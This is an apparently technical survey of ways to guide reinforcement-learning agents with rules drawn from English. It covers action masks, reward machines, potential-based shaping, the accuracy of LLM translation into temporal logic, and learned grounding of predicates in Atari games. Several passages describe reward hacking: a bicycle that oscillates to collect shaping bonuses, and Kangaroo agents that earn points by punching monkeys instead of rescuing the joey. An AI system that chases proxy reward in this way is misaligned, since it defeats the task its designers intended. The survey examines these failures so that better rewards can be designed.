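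Masks work very well when the forbidden actions are truly useless. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to harvest resources in a simple strategy game. On the largest map, the agent had to select a unit by choosing one of 576 squares, usually only two of which held a unit it could command. Agents with masks got the full return of 40 on every map. Agents that were penalized for invalid commands could match this on the smallest map, but their average return never exceeded 1 on the larger ones.

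Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain why learning without masks goes so badly. Suppose an agent must walk down a corridor and then descend a staircase. In the corridor, "descend" does nothing, so training lowers its probability there. Because the same network chooses actions in every state, the probability also falls at the staircase, which the agent has not yet reached. Zabounidis and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the probability at the staircase stays below a bound that shrinks exponentially as these updates accumulate. The probability falls most for actions that are rarely useful, such as descending stairs and opening doors, and these actions are often needed to complete the task.

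A mask prevents this, but with one, the network never learns to tell a staircase from a corridor. When Huang and Ontañón removed the masks after training, the return fell from 40 to 34 on the smallest map and to 17 on the largest. Zabounidis and colleagues trained the network both to choose actions and to predict which ones were valid. Their agent scored 43.2 when it used its own predictions as a mask and 43.9 when it used the true mask.

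These masks encode facts about what is possible, such as that descending requires a staircase. "Go up when on a ladder" is instead a recommendation, since the agent could do other things there. As a mask, it would stop the mother kangaroo from punching a monkey that met her on the ladder, and the agent would never gather the evidence that this was a mistake. On the other hand, a mask that ruled out punching unless a monkey blocked the way would stop her from punching for points on the bottom floor, however many points it earned.

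### Extra reward

A designer can also leave the agent's choices free and pay it for following the guidance. This is harder when the guidance concerns the order of events, because an ordinary reward function looks only at the current step. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe a way to give it a memory. A *reward machine* is a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of internal states, that follows events in the environment and pays a reward at each step. A reward machine for fetching a key and opening a door needs three working states and an end state:

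| Machine's state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: no key yet | Agent picks up the key | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁: has the key | Agent opens the door | u₂ | 0 |
| u₂: door is open | Agent reaches the goal | End | 1 |

Any other event leaves the machine in its current state and gives no reward. Formally, a simple reward machine consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of end states, a function that gives the next state, and a function that gives the reward. A separate piece of code, the *labelling function*, detects which events are happening at each step. It does the same job as BlendRL's valuation functions, except that it outputs only true or false. An expert usually has to write it.

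The policy takes both the state of the environment and the state of the reward machine as input, so the agent can act differently before and after it has the key. Reward machines can express sequences, loops and conditions such as "deliver the coffee without breaking a decoration", but they cannot count past a fixed limit.

The machine above gives no reward until the agent reaches the goal, which could take a very long time by chance. Adding a bonus for each sign of progress can lead the agent to collect bonuses instead of reaching the goal. In slides named after an earlier paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gets 100 for reaching its goal. If each step forward also earns a bonus of 3, then a step forward and a step back earn 1 point together, and the bicycle does best by going back and forth forever.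 Klassen also cites an experiment from 1998 in which a simulated cyclist, rewarded for riding towards a goal but not punished for riding away from it, circled its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the bonus and found one that avoids them. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is then

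F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this is safe, add up the bonuses along any path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting later ones as usual:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the first term. (If the game can end, the potential has to be zero from then on.) The total therefore depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

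In the key-and-door task, the potentials could be 0 without the key, 1 with it and 2 once the door is open, with γ at 0.99. Picking up the key would then give the agent a bonus of 0.99. If the agent could drop the key again, returning the machine to u₀, it would lose 1, so it would gain nothing by repeating the cycle. When the agent reaches the goal, it receives its reward of 1 but also loses 2, because the potential returns to 0. In effect, the agent receives the bonuses early, when it most needs a signal, and gives them back later.

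Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with these bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives no bonuses but starts with the potentials built into its Q-values, so the guidance is a starting point for learning. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other added bonus might change which policy is best, unless it only rescales the rewards.

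This guarantee is useful if the guidance might be wrong, but it also means that potential-based bonuses cannot correct a bad reward function. In Kangaroo, a potential that rose with the mother's height might help an agent discover the upper floors, but if punching monkeys still earned more points in total, the best policy would still be to punch monkeys. The distance bonus that got Delfosse and colleagues' agents to finish the level could have changed the best policy only if it was not potential-based. By contrast, a reward machine that replaced the game's points with a reward for reaching the joey would change the agent's goal.

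Potentials also score states rather than actions directly, so "go right" has to become a judgement about which states are more promising before anyone can write it as Φ. Toro Icarte and colleagues automated this for reward machines by calculating how valuable each of the machine's states is. But Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* that bonuses based only on the machine's state give no guidance when the events themselves are rare, so an agent that has never found the key gets no hint about where to look.

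This may help explain why the reward-machine agents did so poorly in DoorKey, where Murari and colleagues' version stayed at zero return with four keys. That baseline also gave a small bonus for suggested actions, which the theorem doesn't cover. Its failure is stronger evidence against that mixture of bonuses than against reward machines in general.

### A partial model of the world

Guidance can also describe what happens instead of recommending an action. For example, "The door opens only with the matching key" lets an agent predict the results of some actions without trying them. A reward machine contains this kind of knowledge about rewards, and Toro Icarte and colleagues found a way to use it.

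Suppose an agent has to bring coffee to an office and wanders into the office before it has any coffee. With ordinary learning, it would learn only that the office is a bad place to find coffee. But the program has the machine's full description, so it can work out what the same step would have earned if the agent had been carrying coffee. It does this for every other state of the machine and adds these imagined experiences to the real one. By the time the agent finds the coffee, it has already learned something about the way to the office. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this *counterfactual experience* and prove that, with a table of Q-values and enough exploration, the agent still converges on the best policy.

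The proof works because the machine is the reward function, which makes the imagined rewards correct by definition. A sentence about the environment, however, can be false. If somebody tells the agent that coconuts are harmless when they aren't, its predictions will be wrong until it replaces them with what it observes, and some designs never do. RLang, a formal language for giving agents advice, accepts partial descriptions of the environment like this one.

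Even correct knowledge can do lasting harm if the program uses it too rigidly. Toro Icarte and colleagues also tried splitting the coffee task into one subtask per step and training the agent to finish each subtask as fast as possible. The agent then went to the nearest coffee machine, even when a farther one would have made the whole trip to the office shorter. More training could not correct this, because no subtask rewarded the agent for considering the next one.

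### What experience can override

| Where the guidance enters | What it biases | Can experience override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the policy (BlendRL) | Action probabilities, both during and after training | Partly. Training can weaken a rule or shift control to the network, but it can't rewrite the rule |
| Push on exploration and Q-values | Which actions the agent tries, and so what it learns from | Yes, increasingly as ε shrinks |
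| Factor in the PPO policy | Which actions the agent tries | Yes. The factor at most doubles an action's relative weight and fades to 1 |
| Extra term in the PPO loss | How far each success or failure changes the policy | Yes, once the term's weight fades to zero |
| Mask | Which actions are available at all | No, unless somebody changes the mask |
| Reward machine used as the reward | What counts as success | No. Experience only improves how the agent earns the reward |
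| Potential-based bonus | Which behaviour the agent discovers first | Yes. The best policy stays the same |
| Any other bonus | What the agent discovers first, and possibly what counts as success | Not reliably. The best policy may change |
| Partial model of the environment | Predictions about things the agent hasn't tried | Only if observations replace the predictions |

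## What makes a rule drawn from English correct, and how often is the translation right?

A rule that a designer builds in as a mask or as the reward stays in force even if it works badly, and a bad rule that the agent can drop still wastes time before the agent drops it. The rule therefore needs to be correct from the start. "Correct" can mean at least five things here, and a rule can be correct in four of these senses but not the fifth.

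### Five things that have to hold

Suppose the task in Kangaroo is to score points, which is what the game rewards. Each case below goes wrong in only one way.

| What has to hold | A case in Kangaroo where only this fails |
|---|---|
| The rule means the same as the sentence | The sentence is "go right to the nearest ladder", but the rule applies to any ladder to the right on the same floor. As long as each floor has only one ladder, the mother still plays well. |
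| Each predicate picks out what its word means in this game | The rule is to go up when on a ladder, but the code for on_ladder counts a player 40 pixels away as being on it. |
| Following the rule helps with the task | The sentence is "stand still if a coconut is coming". The rule and the code match it exactly, and the coconut hits the mother. |
| The rules cover the situations that matter | Three good rules about ladders take the mother to the top floor, where there is nothing left to climb and no rule mentions the joey. |
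| The sentence expresses what the person wants | "Punch any monkey that comes close" earns plenty of points, but the person wanted the joey rescued. |

People can find a mistranslation by comparing the sentence with the rule, but they have to run a predicate's code on actual game states to find an error in it. Bad advice and missing rules mostly show up during play. Only the person who gave the instruction can tell whether it expresses what they want.

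Two errors can also cancel each other out. If a rule uses right_of where the sentence has "left", and the code for right_of is also backwards, the agent will play well until someone fixes one of them.

### Mistakes in BlendRL's printed rules and code

The appendix to the BlendRL paper contains errors of both of the first two sorts. In one of GPT-4o's five worked examples of rules, the sentence is about going right to a door when the player has the key and is on the left of the door. The rule next to it has the opposite condition, which makes its conditions identical to those of the rule for going left:

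```
left_to_door(X) :- have_key(Player), on_right(Player, Door).
right_to_door(X) :- have_key(Player), on_right(Player, Door).
```

An agent with these rules would get contradictory advice on one side of the door and none on the other. The bad example did no visible harm, since GPT-4o's rules for Kangaroo have the directions right.

In Seaquest, the printed rules don't match the printed instructions. Under the English instructions, the submarine should move in a given direction if a diver is visible in that direction and the submarine is not yet full. The rules for all four directions leave out the condition about being full, so a full submarine that should surface is still advised to move towards any visible diver. The instructions for writing rules also contain no sentence about surfacing when oxygen is low, though there is a rule for it, and they include the sentence about going up to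 a diver twice. Either GPT-4o departed from the English or somebody edited its output.

Errors in the valuation functions are harder to spot, because the functions have sensible names and plausible formulas. The table shows what some of them return, assuming the object is on the screen and, for left_of, on the player's floor.

| Function | Situation | Sensible value | Printed code gives |
|---|---|---|---|
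| close_by | A monkey is touching the player | 1 | 0.50 |
| close_by | A monkey is 20 pixels away | Lower | 1.00 |
| full_divers | The submarine holds no divers | 0 | 0.54 |
| full_divers | It holds five of six | 0 | 0.73 |
| left_of | The player is to the right of the ladder | 0 | 0.50 |
| left_of | The player is well to the left of it | 1 | 0.73 |
| on_ladder | The player is nowhere near the ladder | 0 | 0.50 |

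The function for close_by returns σ(distance), where σ is the same S-shaped curve as before. Its value is 0.5 at a distance of zero and rises as the object moves away. Beyond 5 pixels it exceeds 0.99, so the condition "a monkey is close by" practically means "there is a monkey on the screen".

For full_divers, the code returns σ(1/(6 − n)), where n is the number of divers on board. With six divers it divides by zero, which PyTorch treats as infinity, so the result is correctly 1. With no divers it returns 0.54, and not_full_divers is 1 minus this number, so an empty submarine counts as more full than not full. This might explain why training gave so much weight to the rule that hands control to the logic policy when the submarine is full. If the printed function is the one that ran, that rule supported the logic policy at all times, and its high weight has little to do with divers.

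The functions for left_of and on_ladder test whether a condition holds, which gives 0 or 1, and then apply σ, so they always return 0.50 or 0.73. Suppose the mother is on the same floor as a ladder and well to the right of it, and right_of works the same way as left_of. With the trained weights for Kangaroo, the logic policy would give 37% to "left", 32% to "right" and 31% to "up". With truth values of 0 and 1, it would give 51% to "left".

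All of this is valid Python, and every rule follows the format required by GPT-4o's instructions, so a syntax check would find no errors. However, Shindo and colleagues describe the printed listing as a subset of the functions, and the code they ran may differ. The printed name of close_by begins with an underscore, which programmers use for internal helpers, so perhaps another function corrects its reversed result. BlendRL's high scores suggest either that the code they ran was better than the listing, or that training and the neural network compensated for its faults.

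### Testing whether two formulas mean the same

Much of the work on measuring translation accuracy concerns linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas describe a whole sequence of events. BlendRL's rules recommend a next action instead, but in both cases a translator has to find the conditions in a sentence and combine them correctly.

LTL adds a few operators to "and", "or", "not" and "if". G means "always", F means "eventually" and X means "at the next step". The formula p U q, read "p until q", requires q to become true at some point and p to be true at every step before that.

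Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, define accuracy exactly. A labelling function L lists the conditions that are true in each state, so a run through the states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on becomes the sequence L(x₀), L(x₁), L(x₂), … A formula is true of some sequences and false of others. Two formulas φ and ψ are *equivalent*, written φ ≡ ψ, if they are true of exactly the same sequences. The accuracy of a translator T is then

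accuracy = P(T(I) ≡ Φ)

where I is an instruction drawn at random from those that users give, and Φ is the formula that its user intended. The definition takes L for granted. A translator could therefore score 100% and still produce rules that fail in practice because the code for a condition is as faulty as BlendRL's listing.

A program can test whether two formulas are equivalent by converting each into an automaton that accepts the sequences that satisfy it, then searching for a sequence that one automaton accepts and the other rejects. For example, "if a monkey comes close, punch" could be translated as G(close → punch) or as G(close → F punch). If a monkey comes close at step 1 and the mother punches only at step 3, the second formula is true and the first is false, so they are not equivalent.

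Nobody can look up the intended formula Φ, so a benchmark compares each translation with a *reference formula* that an expert wrote for the same sentence. A program can make this comparison only if both formulas use the same names. If one uses on_ladder and the other uses climbing, the program cannot match them. Researchers therefore give the translator a fixed list of names, or have people or another language model compare the formulas.

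The last option, using a language model as judge, can unexpectedly be less reliable with a stronger model. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) tested translation into a logic for what groups of agents can bring about, using 1,100 examples that two experts wrote by hand. Small models trained on the examples reached an accuracy of up to 0.84, about the same as the best commercial model's 0.86. The judge for these figures was the open model Llama-3.3-70B, which agreed with human experts most often. The strongest commercial models were the least reliable judges because they rejected faithful paraphrases of the reference, sometimes including their own.

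### "Unless" in a spacecraft

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, tested GPT-4o on 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems, one that tracks the Sun and one that manages thrusters and fuel. These requirements are nearly three times as long as the sentences in the usual academic benchmarks, and 63% of them have at least two layers of nested conditions, compared with 10% of the benchmark sentences.

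With no examples to follow, GPT-4o translated 49 of the 112 correctly, or 43.8%. It was very good at picking out the individual conditions, finding 98.5% of those in the reference formulas, but it often combined them wrongly. One requirement concerns a navigation system that can use two inertial modules. While it uses both, the attitude angle has to be a weighted average of their readings, unless the system switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. Write D for "both modules in use", A for "the angle is the average", S for "switched to a single module" and P for "GPS restored". The two formulas are:

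```
GPT-4o:     G((D and not S and not P) → A)
Reference:  G(D → (A U (S or P)))
```

GPT-4o translated "unless" as "if not", so its formula requires the average only at moments when D is true and neither exception applies. In the reference formula, D starts an obligation that lasts until one of the exceptions occurs. If D became false before then, GPT-4o's formula would immediately stop requiring the average, while the reference formula would still require it.

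The reference formula also has a problem. U requires its second condition to happen eventually, so a spacecraft that never regained GPS would violate the formula even if it used both modules and averaged them correctly for the whole flight. The engineers presumably did not mean to require the GPS signal to return. Logicians have a "weak until" operator that allows the first condition to continue forever. A translator that chose it would have produced a better formula but failed an equivalence test against the reference.

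Ma and colleagues improved the results with Req2LTL, a system in which the language model breaks the sentence into a tree instead of writing the whole formula at once. The model starts with scopes such as "always" or "in this mode", then identifies relations such as "until", and finally single conditions. A fixed set of rules turns the tree into a formula. With GPT-4o, the system got 99 of the 112 right (88.4%), and every formula was valid LTL. With DeepSeek-V3, accuracy rose from 34.8% to 86.6%. Building the tree in stages was essential, since accuracy fell to 58.9% when GPT-4o had to produce it in a single step.

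This was a favourable test in one respect. The five experts who prepared the reference formulas left out requirements with exact time limits, such as a response within five seconds, because LTL cannot express them. They also left out requirements that don't refer to time. A person giving guidance in English would not know which sentences to avoid.

### Familiar and unfamiliar sentences

A translator can score much higher after training on the same kind of sentence. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called GraFT. One small language model marks the conditions in the sentence, and another writes the formula, choosing at each step from the 20 or fewer symbols that the grammar allows. After training on 2,000 examples, GraFT scored between 99.1% and 99.9% on three sets of commands for robots and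 similar agents. The three sets contain over 20,000 sentences but at most 369 different formulas, so many of the test sentences were probably new wordings of formulas that GraFT had already seen in training.

English and colleagues also trained GraFT on two of the sets and tested it on the third, where it scored 63.2%, 41.1% or 21.2%, depending on which set they held out. Unfamiliar sentences may not be the only reason for the drop, because in the same experiment GraFT scored only 48% to 73% on the sets it had trained on.

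Examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for models small enough to run on local computers. For each new sentence, it looks up similar sentences with known translations and shows them to the model. On 36 sentences from a benchmark of hard cases, the system translated 75% correctly. But 15 of the 36 had the same structure as one of the stored examples, and when the researchers removed those examples, the score fell to 50%.

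*NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, a benchmark used in earlier research in which 76% of the test items also appeared word for word in the training data.

GPT-4o had help of this kind in BlendRL. The worked examples about going left or right to a key have almost the same form as the instructions about going left or right to a ladder. Its correct rules for Kangaroo are therefore weak evidence about how it would handle guidance in a form the examples didn't cover.

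### Sentences with more than one meaning

Some wrong answers are reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. Andresel and colleagues give the example "every request is followed by a grant". The grant could come in the same step as the request, in the next step, or at any later time, and each reading has its own formula.

One of their hard cases began "Whenever a and b do not hold". In the benchmark's reference translation, this means that a and b are not both true. The system translated it to mean that neither is true, which seems at least as natural. Its answer matched the reference only when its stored examples included a nearly identical sentence with the benchmark's reading. When the researchers changed the formula stored with that sentence, the system's answer changed too. When they also counted other plausible readings as correct, the score without overlapping examples rose from 50%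 to 63.9%. In Kangaroo, the same ambiguity would affect an instruction to use the logic policy "when a monkey and a coconut are not close by". Under the benchmark's reading, the logic policy would take over even with a monkey right next to the mother, as long as no coconut was close by.

Saha and colleagues looked for such problems in four benchmarks. An instruction like "First go to A, then proceed to B and stay there" leaves open whether a robot may pass through B on its way to A. The references allowed it, but Saha and colleagues thought "first" ruled it out. From two of the benchmarks, they removed all 60 sentences (31% of the total) for which the strict and loose readings gave different formulas. In one of the two, the score for ordinary prompting with five examples then rose from 76.5% to 97.4%. Many of the earlier errors were evidently disagreements about what the English meant. But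 people do write sentences like those removed, and an agent has to act on one reading or the other.

Their own system, NeuroSTAR, uses such disagreements. Two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, each write two candidate formulas. A program converts the candidates into automata and finds short sequences of events that some accept and others reject. A language model judges whether each sequence fits the English, and the candidates are revised until they agree closely enough. With the ambiguous sentences removed, NeuroSTAR scored 96.4% and 100% on the two benchmarks, compared with 93.4% and 97.4% for prompting alone, so the extra steps added only about 3 percentage points on clear sentences.

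The first drafts were equivalent less often for longer texts. Saha and colleagues also translated 108 sections of Virginia's driving laws. These sections average 273 words, compared with 9 for the instructions in a robot benchmark. All four first drafts were equivalent for 87% of the robot instructions but only 25% of the laws.

These laws had no reference formulas, so the researchers took one of the shortest sequences that each final formula rejected and asked human raters whether it really broke the law. The raters said yes for 89 of 106 formulas. This test is fairly weak because it checks only one violation per law and cannot detect when a formula permits something illegal. In one formula, for example, the phrase "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit" became "eventually", which a driver could satisfy after a long and unnecessary delay. The same formula did use a weak until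 for the duty to stay put until another vehicle has passed, which avoided the mistake in the spacecraft reference.

### What newer models get wrong

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, with two examples in the prompt. Each model translated each requirement five times independently, and the researchers judged the resulting 450 formulas by hand. GPT 5.2 was right on 83% of its tries, Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 on 75%. The lowest score was 63%, for GPT 5-mini.

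Only two of the recorded errors concerned syntax. The most common error, with 32 cases, was leaving out part of the requirement. There were also 29 badly defined conditions and 23 formulas that could be true even when the system broke the requirement.

The models did worst on a simple-looking sentence that allowed manual override except under two named conditions. On average, they translated it correctly on only 17% of tries. A typical answer was that if neither condition held, override was permitted at the next step. This omits the prohibition, because when one of the conditions holds, the "if" part is false and the formula is true whether or not the system permits an override.

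BlendRL's rules can only favour actions, so they could not express the prohibition in "Punch, except on a ladder". The instruction could become a rule that favours punching when the player is off the ladder, but no rule could count against punching on it.

Newcomb and Ochoa rated each requirement's difficulty in advance, but their ratings predicted the results poorly. All six models got one of the "hard" requirements right every time. It described an action to repeat until one of several things happened, which is close to the structure of an LTL formula. In general, the models did well when each phrase matched a part of the formula and badly when they had to work out who was allowed to do what. BlendRL's instructions are easy to translate, partly because whoever wrote them was already thinking in rules.

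Stronger models will probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a sentence with two reasonable readings will still be ambiguous unless the user clarifies it or the model has enough context to infer the likely meaning.

Another approach restricts what the translator can produce. In a system by Schön and colleagues, a model with 421 million parameters, small enough to run on a robot, answers multiple-choice questions, such as whether there is a place the robot must never enter. A fixed program then assembles the formula from the answers. On a new benchmark for a mining robot, the system made 3.6 times fewer errors than the most accurate language model the researchers had trained for the task. Every output is a valid formula, but it can be correct only if the answers can produce the intended formula. The fastest version of the system doesn't need an expert for each sentence, but for each new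 kind of robot an expert has to choose the questions or take them from an existing collection of common patterns.

### Who can check the result?

With error rates like these, someone should check each formula before an agent relies on it, but the people who most need a translator can't read the formulas it produces. Newcomb and Ochoa similarly point out that giving a model several tries raises the chance that one of its answers is right, but that someone then has to recognise which one.

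Researchers have seldom tested the common claim that logical rules are easy for people to interpret. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, reviewed 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic and found that none had asked anyone other than its authors to interpret the formulas. They then ran an experiment with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. The participants saw the starting position of a simple game of capture the flag and a specification for one team. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it.

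Participants were right 45% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for choosing at random among the three answers. They tended to approve specifications, so they did well on the valid ones and badly on those that allowed a loss. This is less safe than a tendency to reject, because a faulty rule is likely to pass. They were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Familiarity with formal methods helped only modestly.

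Partly translating the formulas back into English did not solve the problem. Participants' questions showed the specification in symbols, as indented English text or as a decision tree, and the format made no significant difference. This suggests that much of the difficulty came from working out what the specification allowed. The task was harder than comparing a formula with a sentence, because participants also had to predict how the game would go.

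Training doesn't remove the errors either. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) used three written surveys and think-aloud interviews to study how people understand LTL. Students and researchers in formal methods and robotics made similar mistakes, such as about what "until" requires. According to a summary by Siu and colleagues, participants had the most trouble translating English into formulas and generally did well at translating formulas into English. So people with some training may be better at checking a translation than at producing one.

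A clearer layout may also help. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications (2024)* reports that people read specifications faster and more accurately when the formulas had several levels instead of one long line. But all the participants had a scientific or technical background, and the researchers excluded responses with low accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about people who would struggle most.

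Newcomb and Ochoa had each model explain its formula in a paragraph or two, and they recommend combining these explanations with a tool that draws formulas as timelines. The drawing seems safer to rely on because it depends only on the formula. A model that misread "except" could still explain its formula by repeating what the requirement was supposed to mean, and a reader who trusted that explanation would approve the wrong formula.

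People can also judge concrete situations instead of formulas, as the raters of the Virginia laws did. Saha and colleagues chose that method because comparing whole formulas with the legal text took too long, even for them. For Kangaroo, a program could show a person game screens with the truth value of each condition and the recommended action. Someone who knows no logic could then spot an error such as an empty submarine in Seaquest being described as 54% full. The choice of screens would matter, because if every one showed a floor with a single ladder, nobody would notice that the rule was missing the word "nearest".

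## Can an agent learn what the words in its rules refer to?

A person can spot a bad valuation function by looking at game screens, but someone then has to rewrite the code, and do it again for the next game. An agent might be able to do some of this work itself. It usually earns less reward when the function marks a rule's conditions as true at the wrong moments, so the reward provides some information about what the conditions should mean.

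### One phrase, three meanings

Shindo and colleagues begin the *GRAIL* paper by comparing what "left of" means in three Atari games. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder matters only on the ladder's own floor. In Seaquest, the submarine can move in any direction, so it can be left of a diver at any depth. In Skiing, the player slides downhill between pairs of flags, and "left of" depends on the player's position relative to the midpoint of a pair further down the slope. People make these adjustments without noticing, but a function written for one game would misguide an agent in another.

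Philosophers and AI researchers call the task of connecting a symbol to what it stands for the *symbol grounding problem*. One could try to solve it here by replacing each valuation function with a small neural network trained on the reward. Shindo and colleagues warn that such an agent might swap the meanings of "left" and "right", since the calculation doesn't use the names.

In Kangaroo, a swap would at least make the agent play worse. The rule for going right depends on left_of, and the rule's head maps to a push of the joystick, so an agent with swapped concepts would tend to walk away from ladders. But it can learn from this only if better behavior sometimes earns more reward. If the only reward is for reaching the joey on the top floor, an agent with swapped concepts and one with nearly correct concepts may both fail to get there. Both would then score zero, and training would not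 favor either.

### A rough definition to start from

GRAIL keeps BlendRL's rules and its mixture of a logic policy and a neural policy, but learns the valuation functions for spatial predicates. Each function is a neural network with only about 2,300 parameters. It takes the horizontal and vertical offsets between the player and an object, divided by the screen's width and height, and outputs a truth value from 0 to 1. Because the network receives offsets instead of positions, whatever it learns about one ladder applies to every ladder.

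A language model supplies a first version of each concept. For Kangaroo, the prompt asks whether a ladder lies to the player's right and within reach if the player walks that way. The code that came back amounts to this:

```
left_of_ladder = 1 if dx < 0 and |dy| <= 8, otherwise 0
```

Here dx and dy are the player's coordinates minus the ladder's. The 8 is presumably in pixels, because offsets scaled to lie between −1 and 1 would always pass the test. The prompt names the game and explains what the condition is for, so the language model had more information than the word "left", although Shindo and colleagues describe these functions as generic.

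During training, the program compares the two versions of each concept at 2,401 offsets, arranged in a 49 × 49 grid. If g is the language model's value at a grid point and v is the network's, the penalty for disagreement is

−[g · ln v + (1 − g) · ln(1 − v)]

This is the *binary cross-entropy*. Where the language model's function gives 1, the penalty is 0.11 if the network gives 0.9 and 2.30 if it gives 0.1. A network that had learned "right of" under the name "left of" would therefore pay heavily wherever the two concepts differ. The program averages the penalty over all grid points and all predicates to get the *alignment loss*, then adds it to BlendRL's usual training loss:

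total loss = BlendRL loss + (1 − f · t/T) · c · alignment loss

The constant c sets how strongly the alignment loss pulls towards the language model's version, t is the current training step and T is the last one. If f is 1, the weight of this loss falls steadily to zero, and if f is 0, it stays constant. With c at 0.3 and f at 1, the weight is 0.15 halfway through training. The language model's version thus has the most influence early on, when the agent has little experience.

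The agent also faces a circular problem, because it cannot tell which rules are useful until it knows what their conditions mean. Yet the reward affects how it learns those meanings only through the rules. Shindo and colleagues dealt with this by splitting training into two stages.

In the first stage, they switched off the neural policy, removed all enemies, fixed the weights of the rules, and rewarded only major achievements, such as reaching the joey or rescuing six divers. The agent trained on this simplified game for 10 million steps. In the second stage, they froze the learned concepts, brought back the enemies, and trained a new neural policy and the blending module for 60 million steps. Completing a level earned 20 points, and any other reward counted as 1.

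This procedure automates one of the expert's jobs, but people still do others. Someone had to decide which achievements counted and make a version of each game without enemies. The list of predicates and the rules also have to exist beforehand, and OCAtari still supplies the objects' positions.

### Results without enemies

The table gives the average scores after the first stage. The Skiing scores are negative, so numbers closer to zero are better.

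| Source of the valuation functions | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3,683 | 983 | Not reported |
| GPT-4o, used as they came | 1,112 | 783 | −5,171 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, used as they came | 910 | 559 | −5,388 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 | −5,086 |
| GRAIL, starting from GPT-4o's | 3,540 | 874 | −5,253 |
| GRAIL, starting from Claude's | 3,625 | 981 | −5,021 |
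| None (neural network without rules) | 1,045 | 453 | −5,492 |

In Kangaroo, each source of information worked poorly on its own. Agents using only the language models' functions, or only functions learned from reward, scored at most about a third as much as the agent with expert functions. GRAIL, which combines the two sources, came within 4% of the expert score. GRAIL agents also reached the joey 2.00 times per episode, matching the agent with expert functions. Agents using the language models' functions unchanged reached it 0.63 times with GPT-4o and 0.51 times with Claude, about the same as a neural network with no rules (0.58).

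The language models' definitions were roughly right, but the measurements were wrong. GPT-4o's "left of a ladder" covered nearly the whole width of a floor, but its vertical band was too narrow. Claude's covered nearly the full height of the floor but stopped too close to the ladder. An English sentence leaves constants like these unspecified, and the agent learned them by playing the game.

The other two games give GRAIL much weaker support. In Seaquest, functions learned from reward alone scored 953, more than GRAIL with GPT-4o and almost as much as GRAIL with Claude. In Skiing, GRAIL with GPT-4o did slightly worse than GPT-4o's untrained functions. The paper's claim that GRAIL "consistently matches or outperforms all baselines" is therefore a little generous. Perhaps the agent in Seaquest can reach some divers even with imprecise concepts because it moves through open water, while in Kangaroo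 a bad concept on any floor keeps the agent from the top.

These averages come from only three training runs, each tested on 100 episodes, so small gaps mean little. In Seaquest, the average scores for GRAIL with Claude and for learning without a language model differed by 28 points, while the standard deviation for GRAIL with Claude was 162. Shindo and colleagues also tried four values of c and reported the best, which helps GRAIL slightly. They credit the expert scores to the original BlendRL paper, but that paper's main results are much higher (12,619 in Kangaroo), so the expert scores probably come from separate runs on the simplified games.

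Kangaroo agents reached the joey more often as their concepts moved away from the language model's version. Both tend to change during training, so this alone doesn't show that one caused the other, but the poor scores of the unmodified functions also suggest that moving away helped. Letting the pull fade also sped up learning and made the choice of c less important.

In Skiing, the left_of_flag concept that GRAIL learned from Claude's version was true mainly in a diagonal region up the slope from each flag. This makes sense because a skier has to start turning before reaching the flag. But left_of_flag had therefore come to mean something like "in a position where steering right will soon help". A reader who took "left of" in its ordinary sense would predict the agent's behavior slightly wrongly.

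### More points, fewer rescues

In the second stage, with enemies back in the games, the agents that scored highest were often not the ones that completed the task. The task was to reach the joey in Kangaroo or rescue all six divers in Seaquest.

| Agent | Kangaroo: return | Kangaroo: goals per episode | Seaquest: return | Seaquest: goals per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 2,589 | 0.65 | 2,216 | 0 |
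| BlendRL with expert functions | 5,925 | 3.48 | 4,706 | 0 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 4,993 | 0.66 | 334 | 1.05 |
| GRAIL with Claude | 8,155 | 0.79 | 868 | 0.87 |

In Kangaroo, where the goal is to rescue a joey, GRAIL with Claude had the highest return, but it reached the joey less than a quarter as often as the agent with expert functions and barely more often than a neural network without rules. It did so even though finishing a level earned 20 times as much as any other reward. Shindo and colleagues suggest that the experts' concepts were better suited to the game's goals. That can't be the whole explanation, because when there were no enemies, GRAIL's concepts took the agent to the joey just as often as the experts' did. The problem seems to arise when a neural network can take control and there are monkeys to fight.

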